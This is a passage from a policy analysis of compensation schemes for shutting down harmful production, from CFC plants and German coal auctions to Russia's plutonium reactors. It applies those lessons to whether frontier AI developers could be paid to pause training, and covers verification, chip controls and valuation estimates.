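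One possible remedy is an individual transferable quota (ITQ), which gives each owner a tradable share of a fixed total catch. An owner who adds a bigger engine then cannot legally land more fish without buying someone else's share. This resembles China's CFC quotas. But Clark, Munro and colleagues concluded in *Buyback Subsidies, the Time Consistency Problem, and the ITQ Alternative* that such quotas cannot be relied on to remove the problem fully. One reason is that governments often base quotas on past catches, so owners who expect quotas have a reason to fish harder beforehand, just as China had a reason to make more CFCs in 1995 to 1997.

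The CFC agreements were less exposed than fishing buybacks to owners adding new capacity, because the treaty set an end date for production. An owner who built a CFC plant in 2003 could lawfully run it for at most seven years, and the cut-off rules made the plant unlikely to earn a payment. Fisheries have no such date because some boats are meant to keep fishing indefinitely.

### Germany's coal tenders

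Germany used the same kind of competition as China to close its hard coal plants. A law passed in July 2020 requires the country to stop generating electricity from coal by 2038 at the latest. Owners of hard coal plants and small lignite (brown coal) plants could offer to close early for a price they named per megawatt (MW) of capacity. The federal network agency, the Bundesnetzagentur, paid each winner the price it had bid, up to a legal ceiling.

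In the opening round the ceiling was €165,000 per MW. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *Results of first tendering process to reduce the production of electricity from coal* (2020), the agency sought 4,000 MW, accepted 11 bids for 4,788 MW and paid about €317 million, or €66,259 per MW on average. Later rounds went less smoothly:

| Round | Capacity accepted (MW) | Winning bids (€ per MW) | Enough offers? |
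|---|---|---|---|
| 1, December 2020 | 4,788 | 6,047 to 150,000 | Yes |
| 2, April 2021 | 1,514 | 0 to 59,000 | Yes |
| 3, July 2021 | 2,133 | 0 to 155,000 | No |
| 4, late 2021 | 532 | 75,000 to 116,000 | Yes |
| 6, October 2022 | 472 | The legal maximum | No |
| 7, August 2023 | About 280 | 45,000 to 85,200 | No |

The fifth round, in 2022, also attracted too few offers and closed about 1,000 MW.

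Prices in Germany's coal phase-out auctions depended heavily on competition. The ceiling was €155,000 per MW in both the second and third rounds. In the second round, owners offered more capacity than the agency wanted, and the highest winning bid was €59,000 (Bundesnetzagentur, *Results of second coal phase-out tendering process*, 2021). Three months later there were too few offers and every bidder won, including those at the ceiling. The average price in that round was €102,799 per MW, and the total cost was about €219 million (Bundesnetzagentur, *Results of third coal phase-out tendering process*, 2021). In October 2022 a single bidder received the maximum price (TXF, *Germany holds sixth coal-exit tender*, 2022). Some owners asked for nothing, which suggests that they had already decided to close or convert their plants.

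The first five rounds of Germany's coal phase-out auctions cost about €700 million for 10 gigawatts (GW), or €70,000 per MW, according to a study by Silvana Tiedemann and Finn Müller-Hansen summarised in Hertie School's *Coal phase-out auctions have cost Germany only about 700 million euros* (2023). The last two rounds could have added at most about €100 million. For the larger lignite plants, which had only two main owners, the government negotiated instead and agreed to pay up to €4.35 billion for roughly twice the capacity. The comparison is imperfect because those companies also owned mines that would lose their only customers, but it is consistent with Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen's view that auctions cost less than individual negotiations.

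They estimate the benefit at about 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide if Germany's current mix of power sources replaces the coal. That would be a cost of little more than €2 a tonne. However, this figure assumes that the payments caused all the avoided emissions, and some plants were failing anyway. *German State Awards €317 Million To Loss-Making Coal Plants* (2020), an analysis by the energy think tank Ember, found that the seven largest winners of the first round had together lost more than €200 million in the previous two years.

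China's tenders had the same weakness. But the German plants could still have value despite their losses. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, gas became scarce and power prices soared, and a coal plant that had lost money in 2019 could make a lot of it. Owners who had sold their right to burn coal had given up the chance to profit from such a year.

The German government wanted some of the coal plants back, so a new law let those that had won tenders return to the market temporarily. By 9 January 2023, twelve units with 4,166 MW, or 40 per cent of the capacity bought until then, had declared that they would return, according to Frontier Economics' *How (not) to auction the phase-out of coal*. Germany was paying to close plants it might urgently need, and it could change the law whenever it needed them, a problem the Fund did not face with CFCs.

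The award rule also caused problems. When a round attracted enough offers, the agency divided each bid by the plant's average yearly emissions per MW and accepted the lowest results. A plant that bid €60,000 and emitted 4,000 tonnes per MW scored 15, so it beat one that bid €50,000 and emitted 2,500 tonnes, which scored 20. Modern plants tended to run for more hours, so they emitted more per MW each year even though they burned less coal per unit of electricity. Several closed while older, dirtier plants stayed available. When Germany then needed more coal power, the plants that supplied it had a carbon intensity about 2 per cent higher, by Tiedemann and Müller-Hansen's estimate.

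Frontier Economics, a consultancy, would have preferred tradable permits to burn a fixed total tonnage of coal. Permits would have handled the 2022 crisis better, because owners could have used more of them that year and fewer later. But someone would still have had to decide how many to issue, and owners would have argued about that number, just as India and the donors argued about US$82 million.

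Germany did better than most fisheries at discouraging owners from waiting. The maximum payment fell over time, and when a round attracted too few offers, the Bundesnetzagentur could order the oldest plants to close without compensation. In the final round, offers fell 262 MW short, so the agency ordered one plant of nearly 780 MW to close, according to its *Results of final coal phase-out tendering process* (2023). All remaining hard coal and small lignite plants must now close by order, also without compensation. Over the seven rounds, the agency bought out 41 facilities with about 10.7 GW of capacity and ordered three others, with 1.4 GW, to close.

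Owners who expect a smaller payment later have a reason to accept one now, but this worked only while closing early cost them little. Once power prices rose, many preferred to run profitably for a few more years and then close without payment, so the later rounds attracted few bids.

### Buying coal to leave it in the ground

Closing a German coal plant does not necessarily reduce Europe's emissions. The European Union caps total emissions from power stations and industry and lets companies trade emission permits, so a factory in Poland can use the permits that a closed plant no longer needs. Germany meant to prevent this by cancelling a matching number of permits.

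Similarly, if one group of countries burns less coal, the price falls and other countries burn more. In *Buy Coal!* (2012), the economist Bård Harstad analyzed this problem for a world in which a coalition of countries wants to reduce emissions, the other countries do not care, and all of them trade fuel on one market.

Suppose coal sells for US$100 a tonne, and each dollar increase in the price leads mines to produce 10 million tonnes more a year and buyers to use 10 million tonnes less. If the coalition cuts its own use by 100 million tonnes, the price falls to US$95. Mines then produce 50 million tonnes less, but buyers outside the coalition use 50 million tonnes more, offsetting half the cut. If the coalition instead closes 100 million tonnes of its own mine production, the price rises to US$105 and mines in other countries produce 50 million tonnes more, offsetting half the closures.

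Harstad's solution is for the coalition to buy deposits in other countries and leave them unused. It should choose deposits that are barely worth mining, because their owners lose little by selling. In the example, these are the ones that would open if the price rose from US$100 to US$110. Once the coalition owns them, it can close its own 100 million tonnes of capacity without foreign mines opening to replace it. The price rises to US$110, and buyers everywhere use 100 million tonnes less.

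The owners of those deposits would have earned between nothing and US$10 a tonne at the new price, or US$5 on average, so buying 100 million tonnes of yearly output should cost at most about US$500 million a year. The deposits would earn nothing at today's price of US$100, so the coalition could pay less if the owners did not foresee its plan.

In Harstad's model, a coalition that buys the right fuel deposits stops leakage and then only has to limit its own supply. The outcome is as efficient as if every country had joined an agreement, even though countries outside the coalition never have to promise anything about their fuel use.

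The result depends on conditions that are hard to meet together. The coalition must act as one buyer and know roughly what each deposit costs to mine. The sale must also bind future governments, since a country could otherwise sell the rights to a coalfield and take them back ten years later, when the price is higher. Owners who understand the plan can hold out for more money. They could also threaten to open mines that would otherwise be unprofitable, which is the same problem as in fishing.

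Buyouts also work only if newcomers can't replace the supply that was removed. Coal meets this condition because nobody can create a new seam of cheap coal, so a coalition that owns the marginal deposits has removed that supply. But newcomers could build more CFC plants, and the higher prices that followed closures made this profitable. Buying out CFC producers was therefore more like buying back boats in a fishery with no limit on new ones than like buying the coal deposits Harstad describes, except where the state kept newcomers out.

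### Russia's last plutonium reactors

The United States once helped Russia stop making plutonium for nuclear weapons. By the early 1990s Russia had shut ten of its thirteen plutonium production reactors. It kept the last three running, two at Seversk in Siberia and one at Zheleznogorsk, because they also supplied heat and electricity to nearby cities. Together they made more than a tonne of weapons-grade plutonium a year, which Russia no longer needed.

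The United States and Russia agreed in 1994 that Russia's plutonium-producing reactors at Seversk and Zheleznogorsk would close by 2000, and Russia promised not to use their new plutonium in weapons. The two governments first planned to alter the cores so that the reactors would produce much less weapons-grade material, but they dropped that plan because of cost and safety concerns. Under a revised agreement in 2003, the United States paid to refurbish a coal-fired power station at Seversk and to build another near Zheleznogorsk. The Seversk reactors closed in 2008 and the one at Zheleznogorsk in 2010, ten years after the original date.

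The payment was to replace the heat and power that the cities would lose, not to compensate the weapons programme. The price was much easier to justify than a claim for lost profit because engineers could calculate how much heat a city needs in a Siberian winter. Replacing the heat and power also removed the main reason to restart the reactors. If the payment had been in cash, the cities would still have lacked heat, and local officials would have had a strong case for turning the reactors back on.

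Closure was simple to verify because an operating reactor gives off a lot of heat and needs regular refueling, and American inspectors could visit the sites. Any new producer would have had to build a reactor, which takes years and is hard to hide. In 2016, as relations with the United States worsened, Russia suspended a related agreement on disposing of its surplus weapons plutonium, but there is no public sign that it has restarted any of the three reactors.

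The case is a weaker guide to how a state gives up a capability it still values. Russia already held well over 100 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, so another tonne a year added very little to its military power. Both governments also wanted the reactors closed, and the delay came almost entirely from building replacement power stations for a few cities.

### Five conditions

Five conditions recur in these cases. A buyout is easier when few producers need to agree, and it lasts longer when new producers cannot replace them. Customers need a substitute, or they will pay someone to start production again. A legal end date that owners believe in lowers the price of the buyout and weakens their hope of another payment. Inspectors must be able to tell whether production has stopped.

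Barring new producers seems to matter most after the payments end. China's CFC agreement met the other four conditions fairly well when the plants closed, but new factories later undid much of the gain. In Germany the substitute mattered more, because the state let closed plants reopen when gas ran short. Meeting the conditions does not make up for a badly designed payment. The HFC-23 credits went to a few plants whose incinerators inspectors could easily check, but the credits failed because plants earned more by producing more waste.

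| Case | Few producers | Entry barred | Substitute | Legal end date | Checkable closure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's CFC plants | Yes, a few dozen | On paper | Yes, until HCFCs became scarce | 2010 | Yes, at listed plants | Listed plants closed, but illegal production followed |
| China's HCFC plants | Yes | On paper | Mostly | 2030, with a small allowance for repairs | Yes, except for feedstock | Payments continue |
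| HFC-23 credits | Yes | Partly, since only existing plants could earn credits | Not needed, since the gas was waste | None | Destruction yes, extra waste no | Plants made more waste |
| Fishing boats | No | Rarely | Fish from the remaining boats | None | Boats yes, fishing effort no | Capacity often returned |
| German hard coal | Yes, a few dozen | Mostly, by law | Not enough in 2022 | 2038 | Yes | Plants closed, though 40% of capacity could return temporarily |
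| Russian plutonium | Yes, three reactors | Yes, in practice | Yes, coal-fired heat and power | 2000, which Russia missed | Yes | Reactors closed by 2010 |

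## Could AI developers be paid to stop?

A buyout of the leading AI companies modeled on the CFC agreements would probably fail at present. It would cost hundreds of times what China's CFC producers received, no law requires the companies to stop by any date, and others could replace them within months or a few years. Smaller payments look more promising, mainly to bring reluctant countries into an agreement and to compensate owners of computer chips after governments have set a binding limit.

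Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. They train these models by running data through thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, which adjusts billions of numbers called weights. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model on far fewer chips. Some researchers want governments to halt frontier training because they fear that systems much more capable than people would escape human control.

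### The nearest proposals

There seems to be no detailed public plan for buying out AI developers. The closest idea is a remark in a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would also require governments to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a facility that inspectors monitor.

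In a note on how the United States could do this, Scher and colleagues mention the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which lets the government seize private property for public use if it pays the owner. The note gives no price or formula for the payment. The clause might apply to few owners, because the treaty would leave large data centres in private hands as long as inspectors could monitor them, and owners of smaller clusters could keep using their chips remotely after moving them.

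The companies most value the freedom to train the next model, and the treaty would prohibit that. Scher and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, specifically the American law that banned ozone-depleting substances after the United States ratified it. On this precedent, American AI companies would get nothing, as American CFC makers did, and only developers elsewhere could hope to be paid as Indian firms were.

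Most proposals that involve payment would reward states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such ideas, describes sharing AI resources and technology as a way to attract countries that are not at the frontier. It cites work by Claire Dennis and others for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, which suggests that leading countries might also like the idea because it could increase their global market share. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a joint international project whose benefits all member states would share, partly to make a global moratorium effective. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, found that such agreements often give states clear benefits for joining or staying.

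Other proposals combine the reward with a penalty. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would give technical support to countries that sign and deny the best chips to those that don't. The Montreal Protocol similarly paired the Fund's grants with a ban on trade with non-members.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which an American company builds a system that can do almost all remote work, and China, fearing what comes next, threatens war. The United States agrees to slow down and lets China verify it. It might also give China its previous generation of models or a share of the economic gains. Under the ozone treaty, countries that had stopped producing paid those that had not, whereas here the country that slows down would also compensate its rival, to persuade it to wait.

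So far, governments and AI companies have discussed transfers from the companies to the government, rather than payments to developers to stop. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI has discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of the company, worth about US$42.6 billion at its March 2026 valuation of US$852 billion, and proposed that other leading American developers do the same. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to take half. A government with such stakes would lose money if it made the companies stop, so these plans would make a later halt harder.

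### What could money buy?

A payer could buy a pause in training. Anthropic has already undertaken one without payment. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that smaller research projects were continuing and would make up for some of the delay. Anyone paying for a six-week pause on these terms would therefore delay the company's progress by less than six weeks.

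Continued research would matter much more in a longer pause. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If a developer stopped large training runs for two years but kept improving its algorithms at that rate, it could match a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is why their treaty restricts research as well as training.

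The payer could also buy chips. Sixteen H100s cost about US$500,000 in 2025, or roughly US$31,000 each, so the chips in a 100,000-chip data centre would cost about US$3.1 billion. But AI chips typically last only a few years, and factories keep making more. Buying old chips without limiting new ones would be like a government buying fishing boats while owners are free to build others.

Chip production would be a better target, for the same reason that the Fund moved from foam makers to the plants that supplied them. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine essential for producing them. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need. China has its own, smaller supply chain. The draft treaty would let the United States and China cap the world's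 yearly output of AI chips. It would also count retired chips as working until inspectors had certified their destruction, which would stop owners from selling their parts.

A buyer doesn't have to close the capacity it buys. *After the AI Crash* (2026), a paper from Vanderbilt University, proposes that if the AI industry collapsed, Congress should turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud, meaning computing power the government provides for public purposes. The data centres would keep running, but a public owner could more easily let inspectors in.

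Finally, the payer could buy a whole company and shut it, but much of what makes the company dangerous would survive. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with public weights. They accept that people will go on using these models, and their proposed treaty would try only to prevent large modifications.

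The staff would also keep their knowledge. Scher and colleagues think probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. Paying 10,000 of them US$1 million a year to do something else would cost US$10 billion a year, and would not cover people who acquired the same skills later. An AI researcher could resume work by renting chips, whereas an engineer who wanted to make CFC-11 again after the Chinese closures had to build a plant first.

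### What would the Fund's method pay Anthropic?

The Fund compensated owners for the profits they would lose by closing. Reuters (2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, reported that the company's revenue at the end of July was running at more than US$65 billion a year, a rate that assumes a recent period's sales continue for a full year. The figure comes from one unnamed source and no auditor has confirmed it. If Anthropic kept 20 per cent of that revenue as profit, it would earn about US$13 billion a year. Five years of this profit, discounted at 10 per cent a year, would be worth about US$49 billion today.

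That is over 300 times the US$150 million that China accepted for its CFC plants. It is also about 20 times everything the Fund approved for all countries and chemicals from 1991 to mid-2010. The 20 per cent margin is only an assumption, and the result moves a long way when it or the others change:

| Assumption | Price (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| 20% margin, constant revenue, five years, 10% discount rate | 49 |
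| 10% margin | 25 |
| 40% margin | 99 |
| 25% discount rate, to reflect the risk of the business | 35 |
| Ten years of profit | 80 |
| Profit continues for ever | 130 |
| Profit grows by 50% a year for the five years | 121 |

How fast profits would have grown, and for how many years, matters more in compensating AI developers than it did for CFC producers. The ozone treaty settled both questions for CFCs by freezing output and then cutting it to zero by 2010. An AI company can claim that its profits would have grown indefinitely, and a payer has no phase-out schedule with which to dispute that.

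The method works badly for a company that loses money, such as OpenAI. According to *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a summary in the Hungarian business newspaper Világgazdaság of a report in The Information, OpenAI could spend US$45 billion more than it takes in this year, on revenue of US$35 billion. Closing it would save its owners money in the short run, so a valuer who looked only at its present accounts would offer nothing.

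Its owners would never accept that. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking new investment at that valuation. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a company is worth US$1.4 trillion if it will earn US$140 billion a year forever. If the profits only start in the sixth year, they have to be about US$225 billion a year. Investors may believe OpenAI will earn that much, but auditors cannot check future profits against records, as they could check a plant's past sales of CFC-12.

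According to UA.News, Anthropic's shares have traded publicly since 19 November 2026, when the company raised US$81.3 billion. A share price looks like the objective measure that India and the donors lacked. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to the company, gives its value at listing as about US$1.5 trillion, which would be 30 times the lost-profit estimate. Most of that difference comes from investors' guesses about models that don't exist yet. A halt would prohibit those models, so the payer could argue that it owes nothing for profits from a product the law forbids. India's case raised the same question about the profits that the treaty had taken away.

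American courts might not let the government choose whether to pay. *Wind of change*, published by betterthanrandom, argues that Sanders's proposal conflicts with the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without just compensation. At Hot Air's valuation, half of Anthropic would cost about US$750 billion. Limiting what a company may do with its property usually costs the government far less than taking it, so any government has a strong financial reason to regulate training and leave ownership alone.

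### The price depends on who else stops

All these figures assume that the company closes. A company that only stopped training new models would still sell its existing ones and would save what it now spends on building their successors. Világgazdaság reports that Anthropic spent US$8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and used only 27 per cent of it to serve paying customers. The other US$6.5 billion or so went on training, research, free users and other purposes.

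Whether the company gains or loses by stopping then depends on whether its rivals stop too. Suppose a developer has revenue of US$10 billion a year, rising to US$15 billion in the second year if everyone keeps training. Serving customers costs 30 per cent of revenue, and training and research cost US$5 billion a year. If every developer stops for two years, revenue stays at US$10 billion. If this developer stops alone, customers leave for better models, and its revenue falls to US$5 billion and then to US$2.5 billion.

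| | Profit in year 1 (US$ billion) | Profit in year 2 (US$ billion) | Total (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 2.0 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Everybody stops | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| This developer stops alone | 3.5 | 1.75 | 5.25 |

A developer that stops alone loses US$2.25 billion over the two years and starts the third year with a quarter of its old revenue. If everybody stops, each developer is US$6.5 billion better off and has no lost profit to claim for those years. Real developers have long contracts for chips and data centres, so they couldn't save the whole training budget. But even if they had to pay half of the US$5 billion anyway, the total in a general halt would be US$9 billion, more than if nobody stopped.

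The little evidence available fits this picture. OpenAI has said that pausing its most powerful models in September 2026 while its competitors carried on put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). Világgazdaság, by contrast, suggests in its analysis of Anthropic's delay that slower development could make the company more profitable. A fund that compensated Anthropic for its six-week delay might have paid for something the company was willing to do for nothing and that may even have saved it money, much as Germany could have overpaid the coal plants that later bid zero.

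A general halt would still hurt shareholders, who paid for growth and would own a profitable company that had stopped growing. It would also hurt lenders, data centre owners and chip makers, who would have reasons to oppose it and could not claim under a scheme that pays AI developers for lost profit. Businesses connected with AI have issued over US$500 billion of debt in 2026, by Világgazdaság's count, and many of their lenders are relying on ever larger training runs to fill the new data centres.

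### AI and the five conditions

Frontier AI partly meets some of the five conditions that helped buyouts succeed in other industries:

| Condition | CFC producers in China and India | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers | Yes, a few dozen plants | Yes at the very front, but many developers are not far behind |
| Newcomers barred | On paper | No |
| Substitute for customers | Yes, until HCFCs became scarce | Existing models, for most uses |
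| Legal end date | 2010 | None |
| Checkable | Yes, at listed plants | Large training runs probably, research hardly |

**Few producers.** A payer could gather the heads of the leading American developers in one room, but would have to decide which other companies to include. Világgazdaság reports that Amazon, better known in AI for renting out computing power, has presented a model called Ergo with published weights. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. These rough, year-old estimates suggest that a buyout limited to American firms would have gained very little time.

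The greatest weakness of paying developers to stop is the low cost of entry for newcomers. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half capacity, would need two years to reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand would need about 12 days and cost around US$31 million. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the best in mid-2025, took three times as much computation, or about five weeks on the same thousand chips. The newest models presumably take far more, and developers must also pay for data, skilled staff and many failed experiments. Even so, paying one company US$49 billion would leave a profitable market that others could enter for a small fraction of that sum, as unlisted factories did with CFC-11 in China.

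Unlike CFC-11, though, frontier AI depends on advanced chips, which nobody can make in a small workshop. A government that controlled where the chips went could bar most newcomers, which the Chinese government never managed to do with CTC. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, recommends that they track chips now and keep production concentrated in a few companies. Controlling chips will become less effective as more countries learn to make them and as better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

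**Substitutes** look more readily available for AI than for CFCs. A company that uses a model to write software or answer customers could keep using it during a halt, and the draft treaty deliberately allows this. The model already exists, so it costs nothing to develop. However, an old model is no substitute for customers who want to be ahead of rivals, such as armies and AI companies themselves. Nor does it replace the medical advances that Amodei expects from future models.

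**A legal end date.** AI development has no legal end date, and nobody with much political weight has proposed one. Scher and colleagues think their proposed treaty, which would last until experts agreed that AI was safe, could be in force for decades. A believable date would cut the price of a buyout sharply. If Anthropic's owners were certain that a ban would take effect in two years, the lost profit in the first row of the price table would fall from US$49 billion to about US$23 billion. In late 2026 the owners have no such reason to sell early. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that individual states have led American AI regulation so far, although calls for new restrictions are growing in Washington as the balance of power is about to change.

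Inspectors could probably detect the largest training runs. A data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because it is large and uses a lot of electricity, and Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect fewer than 100 to be very hard to find. At a known site, inspectors could measure power use, rerun a sample of the declared work, or require slow connections between chips. Slow connections allow a company to run a model for its customers but make it very hard to train a new one, at least with the methods of 2025. Chips that reliably report their own use are probably still years away.

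Developments since then have weakened one part of this plan. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training and worry less about how people used finished models. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation. If he is right, a developer that stopped training but kept running its best model could still make progress towards the next one. Inspectors would have to distinguish a model answering customers from one doing AI research, and both look like ordinary use of the same chips. This is harder than checking a swing plant, where the raw materials at least showed which gas the owner had made.

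### Do the developers want to be paid?

The heads of the leading AI companies ask for rules that bind their competitors, and money is not among their main demands. In July 2026 the letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for ways to slow AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed arrangements that could verify a slowdown and apply the same rules to everyone at once, since no company could credibly slow down on its own.

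Amodei took up the letter's title in September. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that their governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult and would need the government's support. He presented pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage. On that view, a company that slows down together with its rivals has no loss that needs compensation.

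Amodei doesn't want to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes companies can build it safely. A payer can't buy closure at any price from an owner who thinks closing would be wrong, and the CFC producers didn't think that about closing their plants.

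Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists the main elements of the law Amodei proposes, which would apply only to frontier companies. Regulators could block the training or release of a dangerous model. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, and an agency could extend this period. Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do over limits on computing power, but he gives no figures for them. He compares the rules to those for aircraft and medicines. Governments don't compensate companies in those industries when a regulator refuses to approve a product. Anthropic has adopted a trial waiting period of 14 days.

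OpenAI's leaders published a statement on the same day. They want a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and the limit would rise as safety methods improve. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that made people lose control over their future. As written, this is a stronger commitment than Amodei's, but they don't give a number for the limit either.

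Other powerful people reject a general slowdown. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that one was unnecessary, pointing out that his company had delayed a model voluntarily (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, 2026). President Trump promised in September never to "stifle" AI (*Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, Associated Press, 2026). Their opposition matters for payment because any developer that stays out can take customers from those that accept, and could then ask for a very high price to join. India's four producers couldn't do this because the national ceiling bound all of them.

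Critics on both sides would object to paying the companies. Hot Air's columnist argues that the regulation Amodei wants would rest on institutions tied to Anthropic and its backers. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, asks whether the slowdown is about safety or a strategic retreat. Readers with these suspicions would see a payment to Anthropic as proof. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a commentator who thinks the danger is much greater than the companies admit, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's safety standards are still "woefully inadequate" and that the company is racing to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues share much of this view and would simply prohibit the work.

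For the richest developers, the argument for prohibiting without paying is stronger. The Fund paid because developing countries could lawfully have stayed outside the treaty or kept producing, and because they had caused little of the damage. Neither reason applies to American companies that their own government can regulate. Paying them could also encourage more development. If the price rose with a model's capability, developers would train more capable models to be paid more, just as some chemical plants seem to have produced extra HFC-23 for payment. If any frontier developer could be paid, investors would have a reason to found new ones.

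The practical argument for paying is that companies worth over a trillion dollars can spend heavily to defeat a law, and compensation might persuade some of their owners to accept it. But a payment of US$49 billion, about 3 per cent of Anthropic's reported value, would probably not change many owners' minds.

### Smaller payments that could work

Paying states is the nearest equivalent to what the Fund did. A country without a frontier developer gives up little by signing, yet its signature matters because developers could move there. Access to existing models through monitored data centres would be a sensible form of compensation. It would cost the leading countries fairly little, and they could withdraw it from a country that broke its promises. Unlike the Fund's instalments, access could continue indefinitely. If the leading countries handed over the model weights instead, they could not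 take them back.

This approach conflicts with Amodei's. He wants the United States to keep controls on chip exports and limit China's remote access to data centres, while seeking China's cooperation on safety. Benefit sharing would offer China some of what those controls deny it. A compromise would be to let Chinese companies use existing models, or chips in places open to inspectors from both countries, but not let China buy more chips. Governments would also need a cut-off date, so that a country couldn't build data centres or subsidise a developer just to have something to give up. An agreement that rewarded capacity in the year before signature would repeat the flaw in the CFC baselines.

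Smaller firms could claim measurable costs. Under the draft treaty, a university spin-off with 200 H100s would have to move them to a monitored site. If moving them cost US$300,000 and the firm had to rent replacements for two weeks at US$2 per chip per hour, its total cost would be about US$434,000, or 7 per cent of what the chips cost in 2025. An engineer can check each part of this claim, as with the replacement heat for Russia's reactor cities. A small firm is also less able than Anthropic to absorb the cost or fight the rule in court.

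Chip owners might have a stronger claim to payment once a binding limit exists, because many bought their chips lawfully for a use that the limit would then forbid. As with China's quotas, a cap on new production would have to come before any payments. Governments could then hold tenders in which data centre owners offered to give up chips at a price per H100-equivalent, a unit that adjusts for differences between chips much as ODP did for gases. There are many more data centre owners than frontier developers, so competition could keep the bids down.

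The terms would have to prevent speculation. Suppose the government promised owners the US$31,000 they had paid for each chip, and the approaching limit cut the market price to US$10,000. Traders would buy chips and sell them to the government for three times as much. The government could stop this by paying only for chips that owners already held on a cutoff date before the announcement. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to register their clusters, which is long enough for owners to buy more chips or hide some, so the cutoff would have to fall well before that period began.

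A financial crash would make a buyback much cheaper, and lenders are already nervous. Over three months in late 2026, the extra interest that investors demand to lend to CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, rose by 5.57 percentage points, according to Világgazdaság. After a crash, some data centres would probably close without any payment, as some German coal plants would have. But a bankrupt company's chips would not fall into disrepair like a disused chemical plant. Its creditors would sell them, and a newcomer could buy a failed developer's computing power at a discount. Buying those chips and keeping them in monitored data centres would prevent this, so a buyback would still be useful after the original owners had stopped.
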